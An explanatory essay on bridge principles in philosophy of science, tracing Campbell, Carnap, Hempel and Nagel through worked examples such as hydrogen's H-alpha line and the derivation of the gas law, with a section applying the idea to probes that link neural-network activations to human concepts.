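# Bridge principles: linking descriptions of internal states to human concepts

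## What is a bridge principle, and which two vocabularies does it join?

A bridge principle is a statement that connects the terms of one description of a system with the terms of another. The standard example, from the physics of gases, is that the temperature of a gas rises in proportion to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. This connects a term that cooks and nurses use with one that belongs only to a theory of matter. Philosophers of science worked out the idea between about 1920 and 1970, mostly with physics in mind. Neuroscientists rely on bridge principles when they link the firing of nerve cells to pain, as do AI researchers when they link numbers inside a neural network to a concept such as "true", though few of them use the name.

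Scientists need bridge principles as soon as they theorise about things that nobody can see. An iron bar expands when heated. Repeating the experiment on other objects extends the finding to all iron, then to all metals, then to all solid bodies. The word "molecule" doesn't appear in any of these generalisations. In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, Carnap (1966) used this series to argue that physicists cannot reach a theory of molecules by collecting more observations. They have to propose the theory as a hypothesis and then work out what follows from it.

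Statements about molecules alone imply only more statements about molecules. Suppose a nineteenth-century physicist assumes that a gas consists of tiny spheres, all moving at the same speed and colliding like billiard balls. She can calculate how often the spheres collide and how hard they strike the wall of their container. She cannot calculate what a thermometer will read, because her assumptions include nothing about temperature. "Molecule" belongs to her theoretical vocabulary, the terms a theory introduces for what it postulates. To derive anything she can check in a laboratory, she needs an extra premise that contains both theoretical terms and terms for what she can measure, such as "temperature".

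### From Campbell's dictionary to Carnap's rules

The extra premise went by several names before "bridge principle" caught on. Norman Campbell, an English physicist who wrote on the foundations of his subject in 1920, called it a theory's "dictionary". According to the encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)*, a theory's hypotheses concern what Campbell called ideas, which have no measuring procedures of their own. The theorist therefore has to add a dictionary of rules that coordinate ideas with the measurable concepts in the laws she wants to explain. Not every idea needs an entry. In a theory of beta rays, the velocity of the hypothetical electrons gets its meaning from an equation for the force on a charge in electric and magnetic fields, and that equation is itself one of the hypotheses. So a theory may connect only a few of its terms directly to measurable concepts,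 while the rest get their meaning through their relations to those few.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, approached bridge principles through geometry and called them coordinative definitions. In Carnap's retelling of the example, the words "point", "line" and "plane" in David Hilbert's axioms for geometry could be replaced with "class alpha", "class beta" and "class gamma". The axioms specify only how the three classes relate to one another. They become claims about physical space only when someone defines what counts as a line in the physical world, such as a ray of light in a vacuum or a stretched cord.

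Carnap, the leading figure in logical empiricism, thought "definition" was the wrong word here. "Line" cannot mean "light ray", because a geometrical line is perfectly straight and infinitely long, while an actual ray is only approximately straight and at best a segment. He preferred "correspondence rule". On his account, such rules only partly interpret a theoretical term, which leaves room for more rules. In *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, Friedman traces this view from a 1939 monograph to its fuller development in Carnap's 1956 essay on the methodological character of theoretical concepts.

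This openness fits the history of physics, as it was meant to. For decades in the nineteenth century, physicists barely changed the basic laws of mechanics and electromagnetism but kept adding rules as people devised new ways to measure magnitudes. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism show how much a new link can add to a theory. They contained a parameter, *c*, for the speed at which a disturbance travels through the field. Electrical experiments put it at about 3 × 10¹⁰ centimetres per second, which physicists already knew as the speed of light. Once they linked light to electromagnetic oscillation, a theory built for charges and magnets also explained refraction, and it led Heinrich Hertz to look for what we now call radio waves.

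Writers on the relations between theories often say "bridge law" instead of "bridge principle". These names suggest different kinds of statement (a translation, a convention, a law of nature), and there is real disagreement about which kind it is, but in each case the statement serves to join two vocabularies.

### Hempel's internal principles and bridge principles

Carl Hempel, who had long worked in Carnap's framework, gave the distinction its best-known form in his textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). He sorted the principles of a theory into two groups. Internal principles describe the underlying entities and processes that the theory postulates, and the laws they obey. Bridge principles relate those entities and processes to empirical phenomena we already know. The teaching notes *Theories in Science* give the example of principles relating electrons to voltage and current.

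According to Hempel, a theory without bridge principles would explain nothing, and nobody could test it. A physicist explains a known regularity, such as the way the pressure of a gas varies with its volume, by deriving it from the theory. She tests the theory by deriving something she can check. Both derivations have to end in familiar terms, which internal principles alone cannot supply.

In lectures that he gave from 1965 onwards Hempel put this more formally. Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, sets out the scheme. A theory *T* consists of two sets of sentences, the internal principles *I* and the bridge principles *B*, or, in a version that Hempel found more intuitive, of everything that follows from them jointly:

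*T* = *c*(*I* ∪ *B*)

*I* ∪ *B* is the union of the two sets, and *c* stands for "all the logical consequences of". The vocabulary divides without overlap into the theoretical vocabulary and what Hempel called the antecedent vocabulary, the terms people already understood before the new theory. Sentences in *I* use only the theoretical vocabulary, while sentences in *B* use both. On this scheme the bridge principles are among the theory's claims. A scientist who proposes the theory is as committed to them as to its claims about hidden mechanisms, and may be wrong about either.

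### A worked case: the red line of hydrogen

Hempel returned more than once to the hydrogen atom, and the arithmetic is short enough to do in full. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that hydrogen's single electron can occupy only certain orbits, each with a fixed energy. In modern notation the energy of level *n* is

*E*ₙ = −13.6 eV / *n*², for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. The minus sign means the electron is bound to the atom, so freeing it would take that much energy. Level 2 is at −3.40 eV and level 3 is at −1.51 eV, so an electron that drops from level 3 to level 2 loses 1.89 eV.

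Everything so far is internal. It concerns orbits and energies inside an atom, and a sceptic about Bohr's orbits would find nothing in it to check. The bridge principle is a further claim: when the electron drops, the atom emits the lost energy as light, with a wavelength of

λ = *hc* / Δ*E*,

where Δ*E* is the energy difference, *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the speed of light. In convenient units *hc* is about 1,240 electronvolt-nanometres. Dividing 1,240 by 1.89 gives 656 nanometres, which is red light. Excited hydrogen does show a prominent red line at that wavelength. Spectroscopists call it H-alpha, and *Atomic spectra* lists it as the first line of the Balmer series.

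The series takes its name from Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher who in 1885 found a formula that fitted the visible lines of hydrogen:

λ = *b* × *n*² / (*n*² − 4), with *b* at about 364.6 nanometres.

Balmer had no theory of why his formula worked and chose *b* to fit the data. Substituting Bohr's energy levels into the bridge principle, for drops that end at level 2, gives the same formula, with *b* equal to 4*hc* divided by 13.6 eV, or about 365 nanometres. The next two drops, from levels 4 and 5, should give lines near 486 and 434 nanometres, and hydrogen has both. So Bohr's theory explains a regularity that spectroscopists had known for nearly thirty years, including the value of *b*. Without the bridge principle, the calculation would give only energies, such as 1.89 eV for the drop from level 3, and no wavelengths to compare with the observed lines.

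The prediction in this example depended on both the energy levels and the link between energy and wavelength, so the observation tested the two together. If the line had turned up at 700 nanometres, physicists could not have known from the mismatch alone which of the two to give up.

Hempel's partition of the vocabulary is less tidy in practice. "Energy" and "charge" were already old words by 1913. Hempel granted in 1970 that the internal principles of most theories mix new terms with old ones, which, as Lutz points out, is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which internal principles contain only theoretical terms. It seems fairest to treat the scheme as an idealisation. The equation λ = *hc*/Δ*E* counts as a bridge because the argument uses it to get from electron orbits, to which nobody had independent access, to spectral lines that laboratories had already catalogued.

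### Why the familiar side need not be observational

Hempel deliberately described the phenomena that bridge principles link to theory as those "with which we are already acquainted", whereas the usual account had linked theory to observation. The logical empiricists split the language of science into theoretical terms and observation terms, which apply to things that people can directly perceive. They did this, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, to keep scientists from postulating fictitious entities. A theoretical term was legitimate only inside a theory whose correspondence rules tied it in some way to observation.

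Carnap held that observability is a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary, and that authors may draw the line where it suits them. Philosophers tend to reserve "observable" for properties such as blue, hard and hot. A physicist will say that she has observed the strength of an electric current, although she saw only a pointer resting at 5.3 on a dial. A voice from across the room is surely observable, but the same voice on the telephone is a harder case, and so is a specimen in an electron microscope.

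Such vagueness is tolerable, since many useful distinctions have unclear boundaries. Hilary Putnam raised a more serious objection in "What Theories Are Not" (1962), arguing that the logical empiricists had confused the question of whether people can observe a thing with the question of whether the word for it comes from a theory. David Lewis, who cites Putnam's paper in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives two examples showing that answering one question doesn't answer the other. "H₂O" is a term from chemical theory, but it names something anyone can see in a glass. "Living creature too small to see" contains only everyday words, yet it describes something nobody can see unaided.

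Norwood Russell Hanson had made a different objection in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho, who believed that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. If what people observe depends on what they already believe, then observation reports are not the neutral evidence that the logical empiricists hoped would settle disputes between theories. By the 1970s many philosophers thought the logical empiricists' account of theories was unsound. Frederick Suppe, in *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?*, records complaints from Putnam, Peter Achinstein and others that nobody had stated precisely what a "partial" interpretation of a theoretical term is, or drawn a satisfactory line between observation and theory.

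Hempel replied by dropping the requirement that one side of the bridge consist of observation terms. That side needs only terms that scientists can already use and understand without the new theory, and an older theory may have supplied them. His example is again hydrogen. A person at a spectroscope sees a red line at a certain angle, not a wavelength. If the instrument contains a grating with 600 grooves per millimetre, the H-alpha line appears about 23 degrees off the straight-through direction, and physicists need the wave theory of light to convert that angle into 656 nanometres. "Wavelength" was a theoretical term for the physicists who first worked out the wave theory, but by the time Bohr used it a century later, it was already well understood. The same word can therefore move from one side of a bridge to the other over time, and the division is always relative to a particular theory.

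Hempel's distinction may not have been new. Lutz shows that Hempel had already written in 1958, while still defending the older account, that the basic vocabulary must be "antecedently understood" and might or might not be observational. Carnap had also allowed for such terms early on. Lutz concludes that Hempel was attacking a caricature of his own former position, and the texts he cites strongly support this. The distinction still answers Putnam's complaint, regardless of who drew it first. Lewis draws much the same distinction when he defines a theory's theoretical terms as those it newly introduces.

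Observation terms were meant to be secure because competent people looking at the same dial would agree on the reading. The "already understood" terms that Hempel put in their place are much less secure, because people can use a word fluently for centuries without any agreed way of telling when it applies.

### Three places where scientists look for bridges

In the classic use, which the hydrogen case illustrates, a bridge principle links a theory to something people can measure. A second use links two theories, each with its own laws. The statement that links temperature to molecular motion can do either, depending on what "temperature" means. If a chemist means whatever her thermometer reads, the statement links a theory to a measurement. If she means the quantity in the laws of thermodynamics, the same statement links thermodynamics to mechanics and could serve as a premise for deriving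 the laws of one from the laws of the other. Ernest Nagel made this use central to his account of reduction.

Scientists also look for bridges between the internal states of a brain or a machine and psychological concepts such as pain, seeing red, and believing that it is raining. These concepts fit the old scheme poorly. "Believes" is not on the philosopher's list with "blue" and "hot", and no instrument measures a belief as simply and directly as an ammeter measures a current. But children use such words competently long before they have heard of a nerve cell, so the words fit Hempel's description of an antecedent vocabulary. This is one reason to prefer his description here.

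Bridge principles are especially hard to establish when they link brain states to human concepts such as fear. Before Bohr proposed his model of the atom, spectroscopists had agreed on the wavelengths of hydrogen to several digits, and a theory that failed to match them was in trouble. Nobody has comparable measurements of fear. A researcher who proposes a link between a brain state and fear may face doubt about the brain state, about the link, and about whether "fear" refers to a single thing.

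### Human concepts and the inside of a neural network

In its simplest form, a neural network is a series of layers, each made up of units that do arithmetic. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (a number adjusted during training), adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Listed in order, a layer's activations form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In a large language model, a network that produces text, a layer may have many thousands of units.

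A direction is a fixed line through this space. How far an activation vector extends along it is found by multiplying each activation by the matching component of the direction and adding the results. In a toy layer of three units with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), an input that produces the activations (2, 0, 1) scores 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0. Another that produces (0, 3, 0.5) scores only 0.4, because the direction's middle component is 0 and the middle unit's activation adds nothing. A direction can pick up a pattern that is spread over many units, none of which tracks it alone, so researchers looking for a concept inside a network often look for a direction.

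A bridge principle links two vocabularies. One describes a network's internals, with terms like "weight", "activation" and "direction". The other consists of human concepts like "true", "French" and "afraid", which people had long before the network existed. For example, a bridge principle might be that when the score along a particular direction in the twentieth layer exceeds 1.5, the network is representing its input sentence as true. Researchers commonly look for these links with probes, small classifiers that they train to predict a labelled property from a network's activations.

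The old division between theory and observation fits this case badly. Activations are not hidden as electrons were, because anyone who has the network's weights can run it and print every activation to the machine's full precision. That makes activations observable by the physicist's generous standard, whereas no instrument can measure the human concept directly. Hempel's division assigns the roles correctly because it depends only on which terms people understood beforehand. They already understood "true", but had no prior grasp of a particular line through a space of several thousand dimensions.

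Bohr guessed at the hydrogen atom's internal principles and could check them against its spectrum. In a neural network, by contrast, the arithmetic is known exactly, and the guess is the bridge between that arithmetic and a human concept. Researchers don't need this bridge to find out what the network will do with a given input, because they can run it and turn the final numbers into words with a lookup table that its designers laid down. Carnap held that the main value of a new theory lies in the new laws it allows scientists to predict, and that tidying up known ones is a minor service. By that standard, a link between a direction and "true" has to support predictions about untried inputs, in cases where the label "true" leads researchers to expect a different result than a rival label such as "widely believed" would.

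## How does a bridge principle let one theory be derived from another?

Physicists often say that thermodynamics, the science of heat, reduces to mechanics. The philosopher Ernest Nagel spelled out what this claim requires in 1949, and at greater length in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He held that reduction is a kind of explanation, in which a theory built for one field explains the laws of another because those laws follow from it by logic. Physicists had wanted such explanations long before philosophers analysed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* reports that Rudolf Clausius, who was among the first to formulate the second law of thermodynamics, thought atomic theory might help explain why the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

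Some reductions need no bridge principle. Galileo's laws described bodies falling near the ground, and in his day the motions of the planets belonged to a separate science. Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation covered both, using the same concepts of distance, time and acceleration for a dropped stone as for the moon. Nagel called such reductions homogeneous and thought they raised no special logical puzzle. He was interested in heterogeneous reductions, in which the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks. Thermodynamics, for example, uses the terms "temperature", "heat" and "entropy", which do not appear in the basic assumptions of mechanics.

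In a valid deduction, a term can normally appear in the conclusion only if it also appears in a premise. Nagel discusses exceptions in a footnote. A statement A implies "A or B" for any B, so a physicist could introduce temperature by adding "or the gas law is true" to a truth of mechanics. But she could equally add "or the gas law is false", and neither addition gives her any reason to believe the gas law.

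Nagel therefore set two formal conditions for a heterogeneous reduction. The first, connectability, requires an assumption, called the bridge principle, that relates whatever the missing term stands for to something the reducing theory already describes. The second, derivability, requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory together with the bridge principle.

### The gas law, step by step

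Nagel's example is the law relating the pressure *p*, volume *V* and absolute temperature *T* of a gas. The derivation starts with *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, in a cubic box of side length *L*. The molecules are tiny, perfectly elastic spheres that exert no force on one another except when they collide. The simplified version below ignores those collisions, which do not change the result.

A molecule moving towards one wall at speed *v*ₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2*mv*ₓ. It crosses the box and returns to the same wall after a time of 2*L*/*v*ₓ. Dividing the change in momentum by that time gives the average force that this molecule exerts on the wall, *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Pressure is force per unit area, and the wall has an area of *L*², so the molecule contributes *mv*ₓ²/*V* to the pressure. Adding up the contributions of all *N* molecules gives

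*pV* = *Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules.

The next step needs a statistical assumption as well as Newton's laws. If the molecules favour no direction of travel, the average of *v*ₓ² is one third of the average of the full squared speed, *v*². The kinetic energy of a molecule is ½*mv*², so, writing ⟨*E*⟩ for its average,

*pV* = (2/3)*N*⟨*E*⟩.

(Nagel's own sketch omits *N*, which is correct only if *E* is the total energy of all the molecules and not, as he says, the mean.)

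Mechanics alone goes no further than this. Pressure and volume cause no trouble, because Nagel takes both words to mean the same in thermodynamics as in mechanics. Temperature is the only missing term, and the bridge principle supplies it:

⟨*E*⟩ = (3/2)*kT*,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

*pV* = *NkT*,

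which is the gas law. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the bridge puts the mean energy of a molecule's movement from place to place at about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Without the bridge principle, only the last step of the derivation fails, but no law about temperature can be derived. This includes Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas varies inversely with its volume, because it holds only at constant temperature. A physicist could derive Boyle's law with a weaker bridge principle, that a gas at constant temperature keeps the same mean kinetic energy. Charles's law, that a gas at fixed pressure expands in proportion to its absolute temperature, requires the stronger principle that mean kinetic energy is proportional to absolute temperature.

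The full bridge is stronger than either, because *k* is the same for every gas. It implies that helium atoms and oxygen molecules at the same temperature have the same mean kinetic energy. An oxygen molecule has eight times the mass of a helium atom, so the helium atoms typically move about 2.8 times as fast.

### The logical form of a bridge

Philosophers usually write a bridge principle as a biconditional, a statement of the form "*x* is F if and only if *x* is P". Here F is a term of the reduced theory and P a term of the reducing theory. In symbols,

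∀*x* (F*x* ⇔ P*x*).

The equation for temperature works in a similar way, because a physicist can substitute either side for the other. Nagel credits John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim with showing that if every missing term has a biconditional, a scientist can translate any law of the reduced theory into the vocabulary of the reducing theory by replacing F with P throughout. If the reducing theory already implies the translated law, the derivation is complete. If it doesn't, the scientist can add the translated law as a new postulate, and the original law will follow from the enlarged theory. Nagel points out that the new postulate might add almost nothing to what the theory explains.

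A one-way conditional achieves less. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* (2011), take genetics as their example. Suppose that classical genetics contained the law that every gene of kind F makes blossoms white. Molecular biologists find that a DNA sequence, P₁, sets off a chemical process that makes blossoms white, and they accept the bridge

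∀*x* (P₁*x* → F*x*),

that anything with sequence P₁ is a gene of kind F. They can now explain why this plant, which has P₁, has white blossoms. They cannot derive the law, because other genes of kind F may have a different sequence, P₂, about which they have shown nothing. To reach all genes of kind F, they would need a bridge in the opposite direction, from F to P₁, and the existence of P₂ makes that bridge false.

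A biconditional can be true simply because two properties happen to occur together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* (2019 version) points out that this is not enough for a reduction. Imagine a warehouse in which, by chance, the gas cylinders hotter than 300 kelvin are exactly the ones painted red. "A cylinder here is hotter than 300 kelvin if and only if it is red" is true, but colour does not explain heat, and painting another cylinder red would not warm it. Esfeld and his co-authors therefore require the biconditional to hold in every possible world where the laws of both theories hold. The cylinder biconditional fails this test because no law prevents a cold cylinder from being red.

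Even this does not explain why anyone should accept a particular bridge. A physicist who knows the gas law from experiment and has derived *pV* = (2/3)*N*⟨*E*⟩ from mechanics can equate the right-hand sides to get ⟨*E*⟩ = (3/2)*kT*. If she then uses this bridge to derive the gas law, her argument is circular, because she relied on the gas law to get the bridge. Lorenzetti (2024), in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction*, argues that Nagel's model is incomplete without an account of what makes a bridge more than an ad hoc addition. He proposes that a bridge is justified when it links quantities that play the same role in their respective theories.

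Nagel himself wrote that if the gas law were the only experimental law that followed from the kinetic theory, the bridge principle would be ad hoc, with no evidence for it except the evidence for the gas law. To avoid this problem, he looked at what else the theory implies.

### Why derivation alone is too cheap

If reduction is just derivation with the help of bridges, some absurd cases count as reductions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three formal worries. Any theory follows from itself, so every theory reduces to itself. An inconsistent theory implies every statement, so every theory reduces to any inconsistent one. And two theories can sometimes be derived from each other, whereas people expect that if heat reduces to mechanics, mechanics does not also reduce to heat. In the gas law example, the same bridge also lets us derive *pV* = (2/3)*N*⟨*E*⟩ from *pV* = *NkT*.

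Nagel had anticipated objections of this kind. He wrote that his two formal conditions could not separate trivial reductions from important ones, and he added nonformal conditions. One was that the assumptions of the reducing theory need independent evidence of some weight. The kinetic theory met this condition because chemists already had quantitative evidence for molecules before anyone reduced thermodynamics, and the laws of mechanics had support from many fields unrelated to gases.

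The reducing theory must also improve the science that it reduces. The gas law works well only for gases far above the temperature at which they liquefy. The derivation relied on molecules of negligible size that do not attract one another. A physicist can drop both simplifications, keep the rest of the kinetic theory, and derive the law named after Johannes van der Waals:

(*p* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*.

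Here *n* is the amount of gas in moles and *R* is Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the number of molecules in a mole. The constant *a* allows for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a litre at 300 kelvin, the simple law gives a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres. Van der Waals's law, which fits real gases better, gives about 22.1 with the standard values of *a* and *b* for carbon dioxide.

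Nagel was most impressed by the connections that a good reduction reveals between laws that had seemed unrelated. In classical thermodynamics the second law and the gas law are separate assumptions, but both follow from statistical mechanics. The constant in the gas law also depends on Avogadro's number, which fixes how many molecules a given quantity of gas contains. Scientists can calculate that number from thermal measurements, Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a liquid), or the structure of crystals, and the results agree. Evidence for any one of these laws therefore indirectly supports the others.

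These conditions handle the absurd cases fairly well. No evidence could support all the assumptions of an inconsistent theory, since they cannot all be true. A theory derived from itself yields no new laws or surprising connections. The gas law leads back to one equation of the kinetic theory, but a physicist cannot derive van der Waals's correction from the gas law alone. Still, Nagel offered the extra conditions as a test of whether a reduction matters, and a theory does reduce to itself on his formal definition. This seems harmless as long as nobody treats such a reduction as a discovery.

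Under the non-formal conditions, whether one science reduces to another also depends on the date. Thermodynamics reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but Nagel pointed out that it does not reduce to the mechanics of 1700. He thought people who claim that one science can never reduce to another often overlook this. For instance, nobody could have derived the laws of chemistry from the atomic theories available at the start of the twentieth century, but scientists later made steady progress on this using quantum theory.

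### When the reducing theory corrects the reduced one

Nagel's conditions are in tension with each other. The formal conditions require the old laws to follow from the new theory, but under the non-formal ones, the new theory should "augment or correct" those laws. A law that needs correcting is not strictly true, so it cannot follow from true premises.

Galileo's law has this problem, although Nagel classed it as an easy case. Galileo held that bodies fall with constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the earth, so a body's acceleration increases very slightly as it falls. At a height of 100 metres, the acceleration is about 0.003 per cent smaller than at ground level. Galileo could not have measured the difference, but it means that Newton's theory contradicts his law. In the 1960s, Paul Feyerabend made the correction of older laws by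 newer theories a central objection to Nagel's model, and others took it up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as a misreading of Nagel. He had asked for correction in 1961, and his defenders allow for approximations. For the gas law, he could answer that the kinetic theory entails a conditional statement: if molecules had no size and did not attract one another, *pV* = *NkT* would hold exactly. But this is weaker than his formal condition, which requires deriving the laws themselves.

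Kenneth Schaffner repaired the model in 1967 by dividing reduction into two steps. Scientists first use bridge principles to derive a corrected version of the reduced theory from the reducing theory. They then show that the corrected version closely resembles the original. For falling bodies, they derive from Newton's theory that acceleration varies slightly with height, then show that the variation over the drops Galileo studied was too small for him to detect. The derivation is still strict, and only the comparison between the corrected theory and the original is approximate.

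Sometimes a bridge obstructs the derivation. Bangu (2011), in *On the Role of Bridge Laws in Intertheoretic Relations*, uses a case involving phase transitions, such as boiling, to question the common assumption that bridges always enable reductions. The standard difficulty is that thermodynamics treats boiling as a sharp break, an abrupt change in some quantity, but the usual models of statistical mechanics produce a true break only for an infinite number of molecules. With a finite number, the change can be steep but is always smooth. If a bridge equates boiling with a true break, it follows that no real liquid ever boils, because every real liquid has a finite number of molecules. A physicist could relax the bridge so that a very steep change counts as boiling, but she would then be correcting the thermodynamic concept as well as the law.

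### Hooker's schema and the New Wave

Clifford Hooker proposed a more radical revision in 1981. Let T_B be the reducing theory, T_R the reduced theory, and C_R a set of limiting assumptions, such as that a falling body stays close to the ground. The theorist uses only the vocabulary of T_B to construct an analogue of the old theory, T*_R. She then argues in two steps:

1. T_B and C_R together imply T*_R.
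2. T*_R is sufficiently analogous to T_R to justify the claim that T_R reduces to T_B.

For gases, T_B is the kinetic theory, C_R includes the assumption that molecules have no size, and T*_R is the equation *pV* = (2/3)*N*⟨*E*⟩. Temperature never appears in the deduction, so the deduction needs no bridge. Hooker's model instead links T*_R to the theory being reduced by analogy, after the deduction. This is the main difference from Schaffner's model, which uses bridges to derive the corrected theory.

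Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and John Bickle developed Hooker's idea into what philosophers call New Wave reduction. They placed reductions on a scale according to how strong the analogy is. At one end, the analogue matches the old theory so closely that scientists may treat the things the two theories describe as identical, and the old theory's vocabulary remains in use. At the other end, the match is so poor that the new theory replaces the old one. For example, eighteenth-century chemists held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Nothing in the oxygen theory corresponds closely enough to phlogiston, and chemists concluded that it does not exist.

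The Churchlands and Bickle also applied the scale to psychology. They argued that neuroscience would either reduce psychology or eliminate it, depending on the strength of the analogy. If future neuroscientists find something that behaves much as people have always thought beliefs behave, the concept of belief will survive; otherwise it will be abandoned, as phlogiston was. Nagel had earlier written that finding the physical and physiological conditions in which headaches occur would explain headaches without showing them to be illusory.

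### Can a theory of reduction do without bridges?

Churchland and Bickle thought it was an advantage to leave bridges out of the deduction, because scientists would not have to know in advance which terms correspond. Scientists first compare the two theories, and the comparison then justifies identifying temperature with mean kinetic energy. This seems right as a description of how scientists find bridges, but it works less well as an objection to Nagel, who introduced his own bridge in the same way. He derived the kinetic equation, compared it with the gas law, and remarked that the comparison suggests a link between temperature and energy.

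The second step of Hooker's schema poses the harder problem for the New Wave. A physicist who has deduced *pV* = (2/3)*N*⟨*E*⟩ has an equation in which the product of two quantities is proportional to a third. Many other laws have that form, such as mass times acceleration equals force, and current times resistance equals voltage. Her equation is an analogue of the gas law in particular because *p* and *V* stand for pressure and volume in both equations, and (2/3)⟨*E*⟩ takes the place of *kT*. That last pairing is the bridge principle. The New Wave no longer uses it as a premise of the deduction, but still needs it to argue that the analogy holds.

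Ronald Endicott criticized the New Wave account on other grounds in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that cases at the replacement end of the scale are not reductions, because nothing in the old theory survives to be reduced, and that the account of cases at the smooth end restates Nagel's model. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010), Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend Nagel's approach directly, arguing that the supposed difficulties either disappear on closer inspection or are substantial philosophical questions that do not refute the model. Lorenzetti describes the view that the New Wave account collapses into Nagel's as now widespread.

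The New Wave's critics have the better case that reduction needs bridge principles. A deduction can work without them, but claiming that it has recovered a particular older theory requires them. The New Wave is still valuable because it allows for degrees of fit. Nagel's formal conditions are either met or not, whereas Hooker's schema allows a pairing of terms to be close in some respects and poor in others, as one might expect for words as old as "belief".

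All these models assume that the reduced theory has laws worth deriving. Kaiser, in *Why It Is Time to Move beyond Nagelian Reduction* (2012), reports the objection that biology lacks both the laws and the bridge principles that Nagel's model requires. Psychology has a similar problem, since it has no law as exact as the gas law for words like "fear". In such sciences a one-way bridge may be enough. If neuroscientists could show that a certain pattern of firing is sufficient for fear in rats, they could use that link to explain why a particular rat froze without deriving a general law of fear.

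## Why must a bridge principle not be true by definition?

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean ("bachelors are unmarried") or because people stipulate it ("a metre is a hundred centimetres"). Other truths are non-analytic, and people need evidence to know them. The bridge between temperature and the mean kinetic energy of molecules is non-analytic, because physicists could not have established it by consulting a dictionary or agreeing on a definition.

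Nagel distinguished three things a bridge principle might assert. It might state a logical connection between the established meanings of two terms, as "uncles are male" does. It might be a convention that scientists adopt by "deliberate fiat" to give a theoretical term some use in the laboratory. Or it might state a matter of fact, such as that a gas has a certain temperature whenever its molecules have a certain mean energy. If it states a fact, scientists must be able to get evidence for the energy and the temperature separately, so the two terms differ in meaning.

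Nagel rejected the idea that the bridge is true because of what its terms mean. A shopper who says that the milk is at 10 °C is not talking about molecules and may never have heard of them. Textbooks on the kinetic theory do not derive the bridge by analysing the word "temperature" either. Nagel held that a scientific term gets its meaning from the rules for using it in its own science, whether or not that science is later reduced to another. Thermodynamics explains "temperature" through the expansion of liquids and gases, or through an idealised heat engine called the Carnot cycle, and neither explanation mentions molecules.

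People can extend a word to new cases and still be talking about the same thing. Nagel imagines someone who understands "temperature" only as what a mercury thermometer shows. He hears that some substance melts at 15,000 degrees and thinks this is nonsense, because a mercury thermometer would vaporise long before that. Then he learns that physicists also measure temperature by electrical resistance, or with thermocouples, pairs of joined wires that produce a voltage when one end is hotter than the other. He can now make sense of the claim without knowing anything about molecules.

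### The argument in steps

The case for requiring a non-analytic bridge goes as follows.

1. People understood the word "temperature", and measured temperatures, before anyone had a kinetic theory of gases. "Temperature" and "mean kinetic energy of the molecules" are therefore not synonyms, and nobody could have found the bridge by analysing what the two expressions mean.
2. Scientists could still stipulate that the two go together. But if stipulation were enough, anyone could "derive" any theory from any other by defining the missing terms to suit.
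3. A reduction is supposed to explain the old laws. The bridge must therefore say something about the world that an experiment could show to be false, and only a factual claim does that.

Step 1 is weaker than it looks, because someone can understand two expressions and still miss a connection that follows from their meanings. For example, most people who can add and multiply are surprised that the sum of the first hundred odd numbers is a hundred squared, but anyone who doubts it can prove it. In contrast, nobody has proved the kinetic bridge from the meanings of its terms, and it is hard to see how such a proof would begin.

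A silly example shows the problem with stipulating bridge principles. A bakery's accounts imply that the price of a loaf multiplied by the number of loaves sold equals the revenue. If we define "pressure" as the price, "volume" as the number of loaves and "*NkT*" as the revenue, then *pV* = *NkT* follows logically from the accounts, but we learn nothing about gases.

A subtler stipulation keeps the usual meanings of pressure and volume but defines the temperature of a gas as *pV*/*Nk*. The gas law then follows from the definition, without any mechanics. But the definition doesn't settle whether a thermometer placed in the gas will read *pV*/*Nk*. Experimenters from Robert Boyle in the 1660s to Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac in 1802 had to find that out by measurement.

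Nagel also rejected a more serious version of this proposal, which is that scientists have redefined "temperature" to mean molecular energy, so deriving the gas law needs no further assumption. He called this "unwitting double talk". Physicists are free to redefine the word, but the law they wanted to explain used it in the old sense. To derive that law, they need the hypothesis that bodies with a given temperature in the old sense also have the matching temperature in the new one. Without it, they have derived a sentence that looks like the gas law but means something else. *The Reduction of Theories*, Anderson's lecture slides on Nagel's chapter, describes this as the need to show that the two senses are co-extensive, meaning they apply to exactly the same things.

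### Measuring the energy without a thermometer

Nagel ruled out a connection of meaning but found it much harder to choose between convention and fact. The argument for convention, for which he cites Campbell's 1920 book, is that nobody can measure the mean kinetic energy of hypothetical molecules. A physicist can put a thermometer in the gas, but she has no comparable instrument for the energy unless she first decides to let the thermometer reading stand for it. No experiment could then show the energy diverging from the thermometer reading.

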